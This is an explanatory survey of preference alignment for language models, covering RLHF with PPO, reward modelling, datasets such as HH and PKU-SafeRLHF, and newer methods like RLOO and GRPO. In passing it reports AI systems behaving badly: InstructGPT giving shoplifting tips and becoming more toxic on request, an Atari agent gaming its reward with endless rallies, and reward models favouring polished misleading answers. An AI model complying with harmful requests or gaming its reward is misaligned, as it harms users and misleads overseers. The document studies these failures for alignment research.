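# Preference alignment for safe and useful language models: PPO-based RLHF, offline methods such as DPO, and the evidence on safety

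## Why models are trained on human preferences

Preference alignment means training a language model on judgements of which of two or more replies to a prompt is better. Developers do it late in building a chatbot, once the model can write fluently and answer questions passably. In the early work, the judgements came from paid human labellers; today much of the feedback comes from other AI models. People have wanted this step to make models both more useful and safer. The experiments that made the method famous gave much stronger evidence of usefulness than of safety, though it is easy to mistake one for the other.

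### What a pretrained model does

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To generate text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far, adds one of them to the text, and repeats. Pretraining adjusts the model until its probabilities fit a large collection of web pages, books and code. Nathan Lambert says in *Lecture 1* of his course on training language models with human feedback that this collection often contains 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more.

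The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*). If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 after some question, and then gives a full stop a probability of 0.8, the reply "Paris." has a probability of 0.4. In reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to each possible reply to a prompt.

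A language model trained only to predict internet text continues whatever text it is given, and the likeliest continuation is often not what the user needs. Lambert gives two models the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained, completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further for conversation, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

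The simplest remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write example replies, and training raises the probability of those replies token by token. This turns a model that only continues text into one that answers. But SFT has faults that more examples would not obviously fix, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) lists three. The training objective does not distinguish serious errors, such as inventing a fact, from harmless ones, such as choosing a different synonym from the writer's. It also pushes the model to imitate all of the human examples, including the poor ones. Finally, when the model generates its own text, it must continue from passages unlike the ones it was trained on, which can lower the quality.

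### The argument for comparisons

The argument for using preferences is older than chatbots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained agents for Atari games and simulated robots, started from the difficulty of specifying a goal. To train a robot to scramble an egg, for example, reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number computed from the robot's sensors, and nobody knows quite how to compute "well scrambled". A robot trained on a rough formula may satisfy the formula without doing what people want. The same problem arises with language models, because "helpful" is at least as hard to put into a formula.

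Demonstrations avoid the need for a formula, but only where a person can give them. A person can't easily show a simulated one-legged robot how to do a backflip with its own joints, but can watch two clips and say which looks more like a backflip. Christiano and colleagues trained this behaviour in under an hour from 900 such comparisons, using clips of one or two seconds. They asked for comparisons rather than scores because people gave them more consistently. Comparisons also trained the agent much better than scores did on the robot tasks, though neither was reliably ahead on Atari. To reduce the number of human judgements needed, they fitted a second model, now called a reward model, to predict the human choices, and used it to score the agent's behaviour in place of the human. This two-stage scheme is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

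The last step in the argument, and the most important for safety, is that labellers can apply any standard that someone can explain to them, so the same method should work for judging which reply is less harmful as well as which is more helpful. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), at the AI developer Anthropic, aimed for this breadth in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, where they defined an aligned model as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. They showed users two replies at a time and asked them to choose the more helpful and honest one. They noted that a very similar interface could be used to deliberately provoke the model into harmful replies.

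Askell and colleagues' own experiments should slightly temper optimism about training on preferences. They compared preference models with models trained to imitate, and the preference models did clearly better where quality comes in degrees, as with summaries. There was little difference where the data had only two labels, right or wrong, and four of the six tasks of this kind were about ethics, including commonsense morality and justice. These tests measured how well a model tells good from bad, not how a trained chatbot behaves. Still, whether a model should refuse a request looks much more like a yes-or-no question than which of two summaries is better.

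### Keeping the model close to where it started

A reward model stands in for human judgement, and it is only trustworthy on replies resembling the ones people judged. Christiano and colleagues saw this problem when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. An agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies.

For language models, the usual protection is a reference model, a copy of the model (normally the SFT model) that stays fixed while the policy changes. Each reply's score is the reward model's score minus a penalty for departing from the reference model. To calculate the penalty, divide the policy's probability for the reply by the reference model's, take the natural logarithm, and multiply by a coefficient, β. For example, if the reference model gives a reply a probability of 0.1 and the policy gives it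 0.4, the ratio is 4 and its logarithm is about 1.39. With β at 0.02, the penalty is about 0.03. If the two probabilities are equal, the penalty is zero. It is called the KL penalty because the logarithm, averaged over the policy's replies, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps replies within the range where the reward model's scores are meaningful, and it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single output. Ziegler and colleagues add that the penalty helped define their task of continuing stories in a positive tone, since the labellers judged tone and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

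With this in place, the method transferred quickly to language. Ziegler and colleagues used only 5,000 comparisons to train a model whose continuations people preferred 86% of the time. Their summarisation models did less well and copied whole sentences from the source. Labellers were supposed to penalise inaccuracy, and because copying is an easy way to be accurate, some seem to have used it as a quick check for accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained and monitored their labellers much more closely. People preferred summaries from their model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Longer summaries explained some of the advantage, about a third of the gap between preference-trained and supervised models at 6.7 billion parameters.

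### InstructGPT

Summarising is one task. The work that carried the method over to general requests was InstructGPT, a family of models that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built at OpenAI from the pretrained model GPT-3. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions. The recipe had three steps:

1. Labellers wrote example replies, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such replies.
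2. For about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine model replies. The researchers fitted a reward model to all the pairs in each ranking, on the assumption (the Bradley–Terry model) that a larger gap in score means a more likely preference.
3. On about 31,000 prompts the model produced replies, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO shifted the policy towards higher scores, less the KL penalty.

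Human ratings were best when the penalty's strength, β, was around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor when there was no penalty or β was 2. The third step for the final models also included some ordinary pretraining text, because without it their scores on standard language benchmarks fell.

About 40 contractors did the labelling. OpenAI chose them partly for their skill at spotting sensitive content, and they were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Their instructions told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data. For the final evaluations, they were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, since these were, in the researchers' words, "what we really care about". Training the model to refuse some requests would have required difficult design decisions,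 including how to stop it refusing innocent ones, and Ouyang and colleagues left those for later.

In tests of usefulness, labellers preferred the replies of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt with examples. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not just learned the tastes of its own labellers. Some of the gain came from supervised fine-tuning, which alone beat the well-prompted GPT-3, but the preference step added more. Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3.

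Those win rates provide little evidence about harm, although the labellers' ranked priorities nominally included it. The labellers also flagged violent content, harmful advice and denigration of protected groups, but these were too rare in responses to customers' prompts to show any significant difference between models. The evidence on safety therefore comes from separate tests.

To measure toxicity, Ouyang and colleagues gave the models 5,000 sentence openings, many of them nasty, and used an automatic tool to score the continuations. A higher score means more toxic text. The figures are for the 175-billion-parameter models.

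| Instruction before the text | GPT-3 | SFT only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be maximally biased and offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, no less toxic when given no instruction, and much more toxic when told to be offensive. The supervised model, which had no preference training, did as well as InstructGPT or nearly as well in all three cases, which weakens the case that preference training made the model less toxic. However, labellers liked the supervised model's continuations least, and its good scores may partly reflect very short or broken output.

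InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on tests of bias. The tests present pairs of sentences that differ in a detail such as "he" or "she", and a model that favors neither sentence scores 1 bit. On the pairs about gender and occupations, GPT-3 scored 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT looked more biased than GPT-3, although it may only have become surer of its choices, stereotyped or not. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by researchers at Anthropic, similarly found that the gender biases of its trained models tracked those of the underlying language models very closely. The researchers worried more generally that such training aligns a model only "on the surface", leaving tendencies that appear in subtler situations.

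Truthfulness improved, but unevenly. When customers asked for a summary or an answer based on a given text, InstructGPT invented material in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, human raters found small but significant gains, which automatic scoring had overstated. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size, even though people preferred its replies to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

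Much of this pattern arose because the training rewarded doing what the user asked, so InstructGPT became better at that whether the user asked for politeness or abuse. In one published sample, chosen to illustrate the problem, the user asks for ways to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 responds with more questions of the same sort, while InstructGPT gives a paragraph of practical tips. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the priority on helpfulness in the training data and call obedience to harmful instructions perhaps their models' greatest limitation. The mixed safety results are therefore good evidence that rewarding helpfulness does not by itself make a model harmless, but weak evidence about what preference training could do if the labels rewarded harmlessness.

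### Four meanings of "safe"

Part of the difficulty in reading such results is that "safe" covers several properties, and a model can have one without the others.

Askell and colleagues ask that a model politely decline to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb. InstructGPT was not trained to do this. A model that refuses every request that looks dangerous, however, will also refuse many harmless ones.

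Telling the truth is narrower than honesty. An honest model would report what it "believes", but Ouyang and colleagues could not inspect a model's beliefs, so they measured whether its statements were true. A model can be truthful in this sense and still give accurate instructions for causing serious harm.

*Withstanding deliberate attack.* Askell and colleagues hoped that a model would recognise disguised attempts to get help with something nefarious. An attacker can keep rewording a request until one version works, so safety against attack depends on the model's worst-case behaviour, which a low rate of bad replies to ordinary prompts does not measure. For future work, Ouyang and colleagues suggested having labellers search for the model's worst replies and adding them to the training data.

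A model that acts on its own over many steps, such as by running programs or browsing the web, can do harm that nobody asked for by exceeding what its user authorised. Each episode in InstructGPT's training consisted of one prompt and one reply, so its labellers never judged a long series of actions. Lambert dates the shift to training models as agents, over many turns, to 2026.

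## Collecting comparisons and fitting a reward model

InstructGPT's training data prioritised helpfulness. Anyone who wants different behaviour has to start with the comparisons, deciding which prompts to use, which model writes the replies, who judges them, and whether the judge gives one overall verdict or rates helpfulness and harm separately.

The prompts matter because a model can't learn much about handling dangerous requests from comparisons that contain none. The choice of replies is less obvious. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how researchers build this kind of data, contrasts fixed replies, often from stronger models, with fresh ones from the model in training. Fixed replies take less computing, but the model in training may be unlikely to write anything like them. Fresh replies avoid that mismatch, but some of them will be poor.

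The difference in quality between the two replies also matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, points out that if every rejected reply is obviously bad, a reward model may learn only crude preferences about refusals and formatting and miss subtle differences in truthfulness.

### Separate conversations for help and harm

Anthropic's HH ("helpful and harmless") dataset comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowd workers chatted with Anthropic's models, most of them with 52 billion parameters, and at each turn chose one of two replies to continue the conversation. In some conversations they asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In others they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the more *harmful* reply.

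The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They chose workers for the quality of their writing, not for agreement with other people's labels. They didn't expect the workers to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred replies with broken web links.

The first round produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm. Later rounds, in which improved models wrote the replies, added 74,000 comparisons for helpfulness but only 2,000 for harm. So almost all the harm data comes from replies by the weakest models in the project.

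The two kinds of comparison conflict. The researchers trained reward models on different mixtures of the two, always with 42,000 comparisons in total. A reward model trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other, usually scoring the wrong reply higher. This makes sense because a good plan for a bank robbery is helpful to the robber, and training only on helpfulness comparisons doesn't teach a model to give it a low score.

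Training on both helpfulness and harm comparisons largely solved the problem for large models. When the researchers gave harm ten times its normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in the one with 52 billion. They suspect that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones.

Asking workers to pick the worse reply also tended to make conversations deteriorate, so after the first turn the data had few examples of a good answer to a bad request, such as one that explains the refusal and tries to talk the person out of the plan. The researchers advised others to have workers choose the better reply instead, although in early trials some workers got confused when they had to provoke harm and then pick the least harmful answer.

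### Two verdicts on the same pair

In HH, each comparison is labeled for either helpfulness or harm, not both. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) collected both labels on the same two replies. Language models wrote more than three-quarters of its 44,600 prompts, using human examples and instructions to break a safety guideline. Llama-family models then wrote the replies.

A team of 28 annotators first marked each reply as safe or unsafe. For unsafe replies, they recorded which of 19 categories of harm applied and whether the harm was minor, moderate or severe. They then compared pairs of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. Some of the dataset's 166,800 comparisons instead have a single judgment combining helpfulness and harm, so that researchers can compare the effects of using separate and combined judgments.

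One published example shows why separate verdicts on helpfulness and harm might be useful. The user asks how to break into a government database and steal classified information. Both replies explain how, and both are labelled "unsafe", with severe harm. The annotators judged the first reply more helpful and the second less harmful, and a single verdict would have lost one of those judgements.

Helpfulness and harmlessness don't always conflict, though. When a user asked how to bribe an official without leaving evidence, the annotators judged a reply that warned against bribery and suggested a lawyer to be both less harmful and more helpful than one that gave instructions.

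People also seem to agree more often when they judge helpfulness and safety separately. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), a related project, crowd workers agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when they gave one combined verdict. This is probably because a combined verdict requires each worker to decide how much extra harm is acceptable for a given amount of extra help, and people will answer that differently.

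HH and PKU-SafeRLHF are old datasets for this field, but researchers still use them. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026), for example, uses both.

### Scores from another model

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) replaced human judges with OpenAI's GPT-4 in *UltraFeedback*. For each of 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, they collected answers from four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. The pool included strong and weak models from the same families, so that a recognisable style would not always go with good answers.

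GPT-4 then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on four aspects: following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It was given a written standard for each score and all four replies together, and had to give reasons for its scores. This produced about 340,000 pairs, far more than the researchers could have paid people to judge.

The four aspects in UltraFeedback cover usefulness and accuracy but not harm. Cui and colleagues did not deliberately add conversations about safety, and they warned that models trained on the data might still produce toxic or unethical text when provoked.

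*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also has a model judge each aspect with a separate prompt. The honesty prompt lists refusing to answer as a sign of uncertainty, along with phrases such as "I guess". That is reasonable for a trivia question, but a model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb isn't expressing uncertainty.

### Turning comparisons into scores

A reward model is usually a language model modified to produce a score instead of text. The Bradley–Terry model, which InstructGPT's researchers also used, connects those scores to people's choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies to the same prompt, then

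P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores predict an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring reply 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. The formula on the right is called the logistic function.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is

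loss = −ln P(preferred reply beats rejected reply)

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred reply 1 point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below. Pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order change it most during training, while pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly affect it. This is logistic regression on differences in score.

The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every reply to a prompt would not change them. A single score, whether zero or high, therefore has no meaning by itself. This matters for safety because, given two sets of bomb-making instructions, a reward model can learn that the vaguer set is better without learning that both are unacceptable.

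The safe and unsafe labels in PKU-SafeRLHF help fill this gap. Ji and colleagues used them to train a second model to score harmful replies above zero and harmless ones below. Its zero point roughly matched where human raters separated safe replies from unsafe ones.

### What the formula leaves out

The Bradley–Terry model represents how likely people are to prefer one reply to another, not how strongly they prefer it. A reply therefore gets a much higher reward than its alternative if nearly everyone slightly prefers it, but only a slightly higher one if a bare majority strongly prefers it. Anthropic's interface let workers record how strongly they preferred a reply, but the researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so dislike of a clumsy phrase counted as much as alarm at a dangerous answer.

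Reward scores also fail to capture disagreement between groups. Suppose 70% of judges always prefer a blunt answer and 30% always prefer a cautious one. The reward model learns to score the blunt answer 0.85 higher, just as it would if every judge chose the blunt answer 70% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that pairwise labels alone cannot reveal such a mixture of preferences, and that researchers would need rankings of three or more replies. It also points out that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because different qualities decide each comparison, a pattern that no set of scores can fit.

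Careless judges also distort the scores. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models this by adding a number for each judge's commitment, from 0 for one who labels at random to 1 for the ideal judge. If that number multiplies the score gap, a judge at 0.5 will pick the better of two replies 73% of the time when an ideal judge would pick it 88% of the time. An ordinary reward model can't distinguish this lower rate from the effect of a smaller difference in quality.

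*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) turns the judges' votes into a fraction, counting a tie as half a vote for each side. With two votes for A, one for B and one tie, the label is 0.625 in favour of A rather than simply "A". This simple change preserves the size of the split, but not which judges took which side.

Whether the split between judges is worth keeping depends on its cause. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, caused by things like inattention and unclear guidelines, from disagreement that comes from judges' own beliefs and experiences, and argues that researchers should record and study the latter. Much of the disagreement about harm probably comes from these beliefs and experiences. Clearer guidelines would make those labels more uniform, but only by imposing the view of whoever wrote the guidelines.

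Disagreement between judges is hard to study because few public datasets keep each judge's labels. MultiPref does, and it has 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowd workers and two experts. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that the two groups disagreed substantially on individual comparisons but ranked the dataset's six models in the same order. This result is more reassuring for choosing the best model than for training a reward model, which learns from the individual comparisons. The rankings may also have matched largely because there were so few models. With ten models, the same amount of disagreement would change the ranking with a probability of 0.86.

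### How well reward models predict people

Researchers usually test a reward model by measuring its accuracy on comparisons held out from training, where guessing would score 50%. Anthropic's final reward model reached 74% on pairs from the first round of HH, 70% on the second and 67% on the last. Accuracy fell because the later replies were better, and good replies are harder to tell apart.

These figures are better than they look, given how much people disagree. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers only about 63% of the time. The reward model could do better than that because it had learned the crowd workers' particular tastes. High accuracy therefore means that a reward model has captured the preferences of the people who labelled the data, which other people may not share.

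The probabilities were also fairly reliable. For reward models trained only on helpfulness, people chose the higher-scoring reply about as often as the Bradley–Terry formula predicted. Models trained on both kinds of comparison were slightly underconfident.

A reward model with high average accuracy can still make bad mistakes. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, Anthropic's reward model scored 86%, compared with a human average of 75% reported by Google researchers. Yet in each of its three most confident errors, it scored a polished but misleading answer higher than an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, the higher-scoring answer explained American presidential elections at length but gave the wrong number of electors.

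A reward model trained on a language model's labels can predict human choices nearly as well as one trained on labels from people. A reward model that Cui and colleagues trained only on GPT-4's scores matched the human choice in 66.7% of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. Adding human comparisons to the training data, including Anthropic's own, raised this to 71.0%. Scoring four aspects of each response separately, instead of using a single overall score, raised accuracy from 62% to 65% on one of the four test sets and made little difference on the other three.

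### People or models as judges

Model judges cost less than human ones. They are also useful because people often disagree too much about complex reasoning and coding to provide a clear signal, as Song reports. For harm, researchers also hope that model judges can help supervise systems that people could not check unaided. *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, used a model to judge which replies were less harmful according to written principles, while people still judged helpfulness.

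A reward model is a kind of model judge, even when people supplied all the labels. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) treats it as another annotator to compare with the humans, because the reward model's preferences are the ones that steer the trained model, and it learns them from a relatively small amount of human feedback.

Song's survey lists three biases in model judges: they favour replies from their own family of models, longer replies, and whichever reply comes first. To counter these, researchers can use a judge from another family, correct for length, and show each pair in both orders. They can also average the verdicts of several judges, which reduces random variation but won't remove a bias that all the judges share. The bias toward longer replies may well be shared.

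The best evidence for model judges is how often they agree with people. Cui and colleagues had three students judge 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed, so guessing would produce agreement a third of the time. Any two students agreed on between 55% and 58% of the pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with each student on about 60%. GPT-4 did less well on coding, mathematics and logic, where an expert who checked the answers agreed more closely with the students than with GPT-4.

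Those pairs came from general chat and instruction datasets, so we can learn little from them about judging harm. PKU-SafeRLHF does cover harm, and GPT-4 and the crowd workers agreed on 82.3% of its labels. But the workers had seen GPT-4's suggested labels and reasoning before they decided. GPT-4 also checked their work first, and batches in which it approved fewer than 80% of the labels went back to be redone.

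## Training with PPO and what makes it difficult

A reward model scores replies, but developers still need a way to update the policy's parameters using those scores. The original RLHF method used PPO (proximal policy optimization) for this, a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017.

### The objective

PPO tries to maximise the following quantity, averaged over the prompts x and the replies y that the policy writes:

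r(x, y) − β ln [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

This is the reward model's score r minus the KL penalty, where π is the policy's probability for the reply and π_ref is the reference model's. Suppose the reward model gives a reply a score of 2.0, the logarithm is 10 and β is 0.05. The penalty is then 0.5, and the reward is 1.5.

A log probability ratio of 10 for a reply means the policy is about 22,000 times likelier than the reference model to write that exact reply. In a reply of 100 tokens, making each token about 10% likelier, on average, is enough to produce this ratio.

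Nobody can compute an average over every possible reply, so training relies on samples. In a Stanford lecture, Sharma, in *The Post-Training Frontier*, derives the rule that makes this possible. The average reward is a sum, over all replies, of each reply's probability times its reward R. The gradient (the direction in which to move the parameters to raise that sum fastest) therefore contains the gradient of each probability. Because the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of ln π, the whole sum can be rewritten as an average over replies that the policy itself writes:

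gradient of average reward = average of [ R(y) × gradient of ln π(y | x) ]

So we can train the model by sampling replies and raising the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward, but this rule is noisy. If every reward is positive, every sampled reply becomes more likely, including the poor ones, and the difference between good and poor replies only becomes clear over many samples. Much of PPO is designed to reduce this noise and get more use out of each sample.

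### One PPO update

In each update, the policy first generates replies to a batch of prompts. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used 512 replies at a time by default. The reward model scores each finished reply, and the KL penalty applies to each token. In the example above, the penalty subtracts an average of 0.005 at each of the 100 tokens, and the reward model's score of 2.0 is added at the last one.

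A fourth model, the value model or critic, uses the prompt and the reply so far to estimate how much reward is still to come. The advantage is the actual reward from that point on minus this estimate. Suppose the value model estimates 1.1 at the start of the reply and the actual total is 1.5. The first token then has an advantage of 0.4, and training makes it more likely. Halfway through, half of the penalty has already been applied, so 1.75 is still to come. If the value model now estimates 1.9, the next token has an advantage of −0.15 and becomes less likely. The value model thus lets tokens in the same reply get different amounts of credit, even though the reward model scored only the whole reply.

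A setting called λ controls how much PPO relies on the value model. When λ is 1, the advantage uses the reward that actually followed, as in this example. A lower λ partly replaces that reward with the value model's later estimates, which vary less from sample to sample but may be wrong.

The policy is then ready to change. PPO usually takes several steps on each batch (Xu and colleagues split theirs into four parts), so after the first step the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the replies. For each token, PPO therefore computes the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the policy wrote it. With A for the advantage, it then maximises

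min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" means that a ratio outside the range is replaced by the nearest end of it. If ε is 0.2, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

PPO's clipping keeps the policy from taking a good change too far, but still lets training reverse a bad one. For example, if a token's probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.26, the ratio is 1.3, which is above a clipping limit of 1.2. With an advantage of 0.4, the unclipped value is 0.52 and the clipped value is 0.48. PPO uses the smaller value, 0.48, which stays the same if the ratio rises further, so the token no longer contributes to the policy gradient. With an advantage of −0.4, the values are −0.52 and −0.48. The unclipped value is now smaller, so training continues to lower the token's probability.

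The clip only limits movement away from the policy that generated the current batch. Many small steps can still add up to a large change, so the KL penalty remains necessary. Training also updates the value model on each batch, using similar steps to bring its estimates closer to the actual rewards. The updated policy then generates new replies, and the cycle repeats.

### Costs and settings

PPO typically keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. The value model is usually as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). If each model has 7 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, the parameters alone take up 56 gigabytes. The policy and the value model need considerably more memory than their parameters take up because both are being trained.

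Generating the replies is also slow, because the policy has to produce new ones one token at a time in every round of PPO. Supervised fine-tuning uses existing replies, so it can process all the tokens of a reply at once.

PPO also has many settings to tune. Xu and colleagues had to choose separate learning rates for the policy and the value model, the batch size, how to split each batch, λ, β, a cap on reward scores, and how randomly the policy samples text. Some of these choices matter a lot. Xu and colleagues tested the trained models on chat prompts from Anthropic's HH dataset and scored them with a reward model that was not used in training. The supervised model scored 0.532. PPO scored 0.718 with β at 0.1 but only 0.629 with β at 0.2, so doubling the penalty removed about half of PPO's gain over the supervised model.

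Removing the penalty entirely did little damage in that test, with a score of 0.705. People had rated InstructGPT poorly when it was trained without a penalty, so the automatic score may have missed faults that people would notice.

Xu and colleagues also started from a plain version of PPO, with a batch of 64, and added three changes one after another:

- Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages so that their typical size stays the same from batch to batch.
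- A larger batch averages out more of the noise.
- A slowly updated reference model follows the policy at a distance instead of staying fixed, so the penalty does not hold the policy so close to the SFT model.

The table gives the chat score and the share of APPS programming problems that the coding model solved within five attempts. The chat model had 7 billion parameters and the coding model had 34 billion.

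| Training | Chat score | Introductory problems | Interview problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Plain PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + slowly updated reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

Plain PPO more than halved the success rate on introductory problems, while the three changes together raised it well above the supervised model's rate. Testing only plain PPO would have suggested that PPO does not work for coding.

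But the coding runs didn't use human preferences; a program earned 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. In the chat runs, which did learn from preferences, plain PPO achieved more than nine-tenths of the total gain. So these results show that poor settings can ruin a PPO run, but they don't show that ordinary preference training is so fragile.

The slowly updated reference model may also suit chat less well than coding, because it weakens the limit on how far the policy can drift from the SFT model. Drift matters less in coding, where a program that passes all its tests is probably a real improvement. Chat relies on a learned reward model, which is easier to exploit, and the limit on drift is one of the main protections against that. Using the slowly updated reference model for chat raised the score by only 0.002.

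### Online training without a value model

PPO is an online method, meaning it learns from replies the policy generates during training. Developers can keep this feature without using much of the rest of PPO.

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models mostly don't need PPO's protection against large, noisy updates. A single such update can wreck a traditional reinforcement learning agent, which may start from random behaviour, but a fine-tuned language model starts out competent, with most of its probability on a few plausible next tokens. In the paper's PPO runs, the clip took effect less than 5% of the time on average, and removing it slightly improved the results. Rewards were highest with λ at 1, the setting that relies least on the value model's estimates, and fell steadily as λ fell.

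They went back to REINFORCE, a method from 1992 that amounts to the sampling rule above. It treats the whole reply as a single action, so it doesn't compute a separate advantage for each token. To reduce noise, it subtracts a baseline from each reward, such as the average of all rewards so far in training, so a reply becomes more likely only if its reward is above the baseline.

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several replies to the same prompt and uses a better baseline for each reply: the average reward of the others. This adjusts for the prompt's difficulty, which is a large part of what PPO's value model is meant to estimate. RLOO needs neither a value model nor PPO's clipping.

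GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3, also compares several replies to one prompt. It subtracts the average reward of the whole group and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. It drops the value model but keeps PPO's clip, and it applies the KL penalty as a separate term instead of subtracting it from the reward. For four replies to one prompt, the two methods would give these advantages:

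| Reward | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | +1.00 | +1.34 |
| 1.5 | +0.33 | +0.45 |
| 1.0 | −0.33 | −0.45 |
| 0.5 | −1.00 | −1.34 |

The results look similar here. But if all four rewards were ten times smaller, RLOO's advantages would also be ten times smaller, while GRPO's would not change. GRPO therefore updates the policy just as strongly when the rewards are nearly equal as when they differ widely. If the reward model is noisy, many of the small differences in reward will be meaningless.

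*CATPO* (2026) lists this kind of normalisation and a length-related bias among GRPO's known biases. According to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), a corrected version called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") addresses a bias in the training procedure and an artificial growth in reply length.

Both RLOO and GRPO save memory at the price of more writing, since the policy has to produce several replies to every prompt.

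Ahmadian and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each trained model's replies with replies from the datasets. The figures are the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won. Llama (7 billion parameters) and Pythia (6.9 billion) are both open models.

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | HH chat (Pythia) | HH chat (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| REINFORCE with average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
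| RLOO, four replies per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The gap on chat is suspiciously large, and the lengths of the replies suggest that something went wrong in the PPO run. The Llama model trained with PPO wrote replies averaging about 16 tokens, while the one trained with RLOO averaged about 61. Xu and colleagues, using a similar model and the same dataset, found that the PPO model's replies beat the dataset's preferred replies 57% of the time, lost 22% of the time, and tied otherwise. Ahmadian and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence that RLOO is easy to get working than that it beats well-tuned PPO.

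They also measured how much reward varied between replies. A small spread is better for safety, because the replies with very low rewards may be the harmful ones. PPO had the smallest spread, at 2.3 compared with 3.1 for RLOO with four replies, though very short replies may differ less just because they are short.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes PPO with a value model as the formerly dominant approach and says that recent work favours methods without one, such as GRPO. *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports that modern training systems still use PPO's clipped objective, but that GRPO changes how they compute the advantages.

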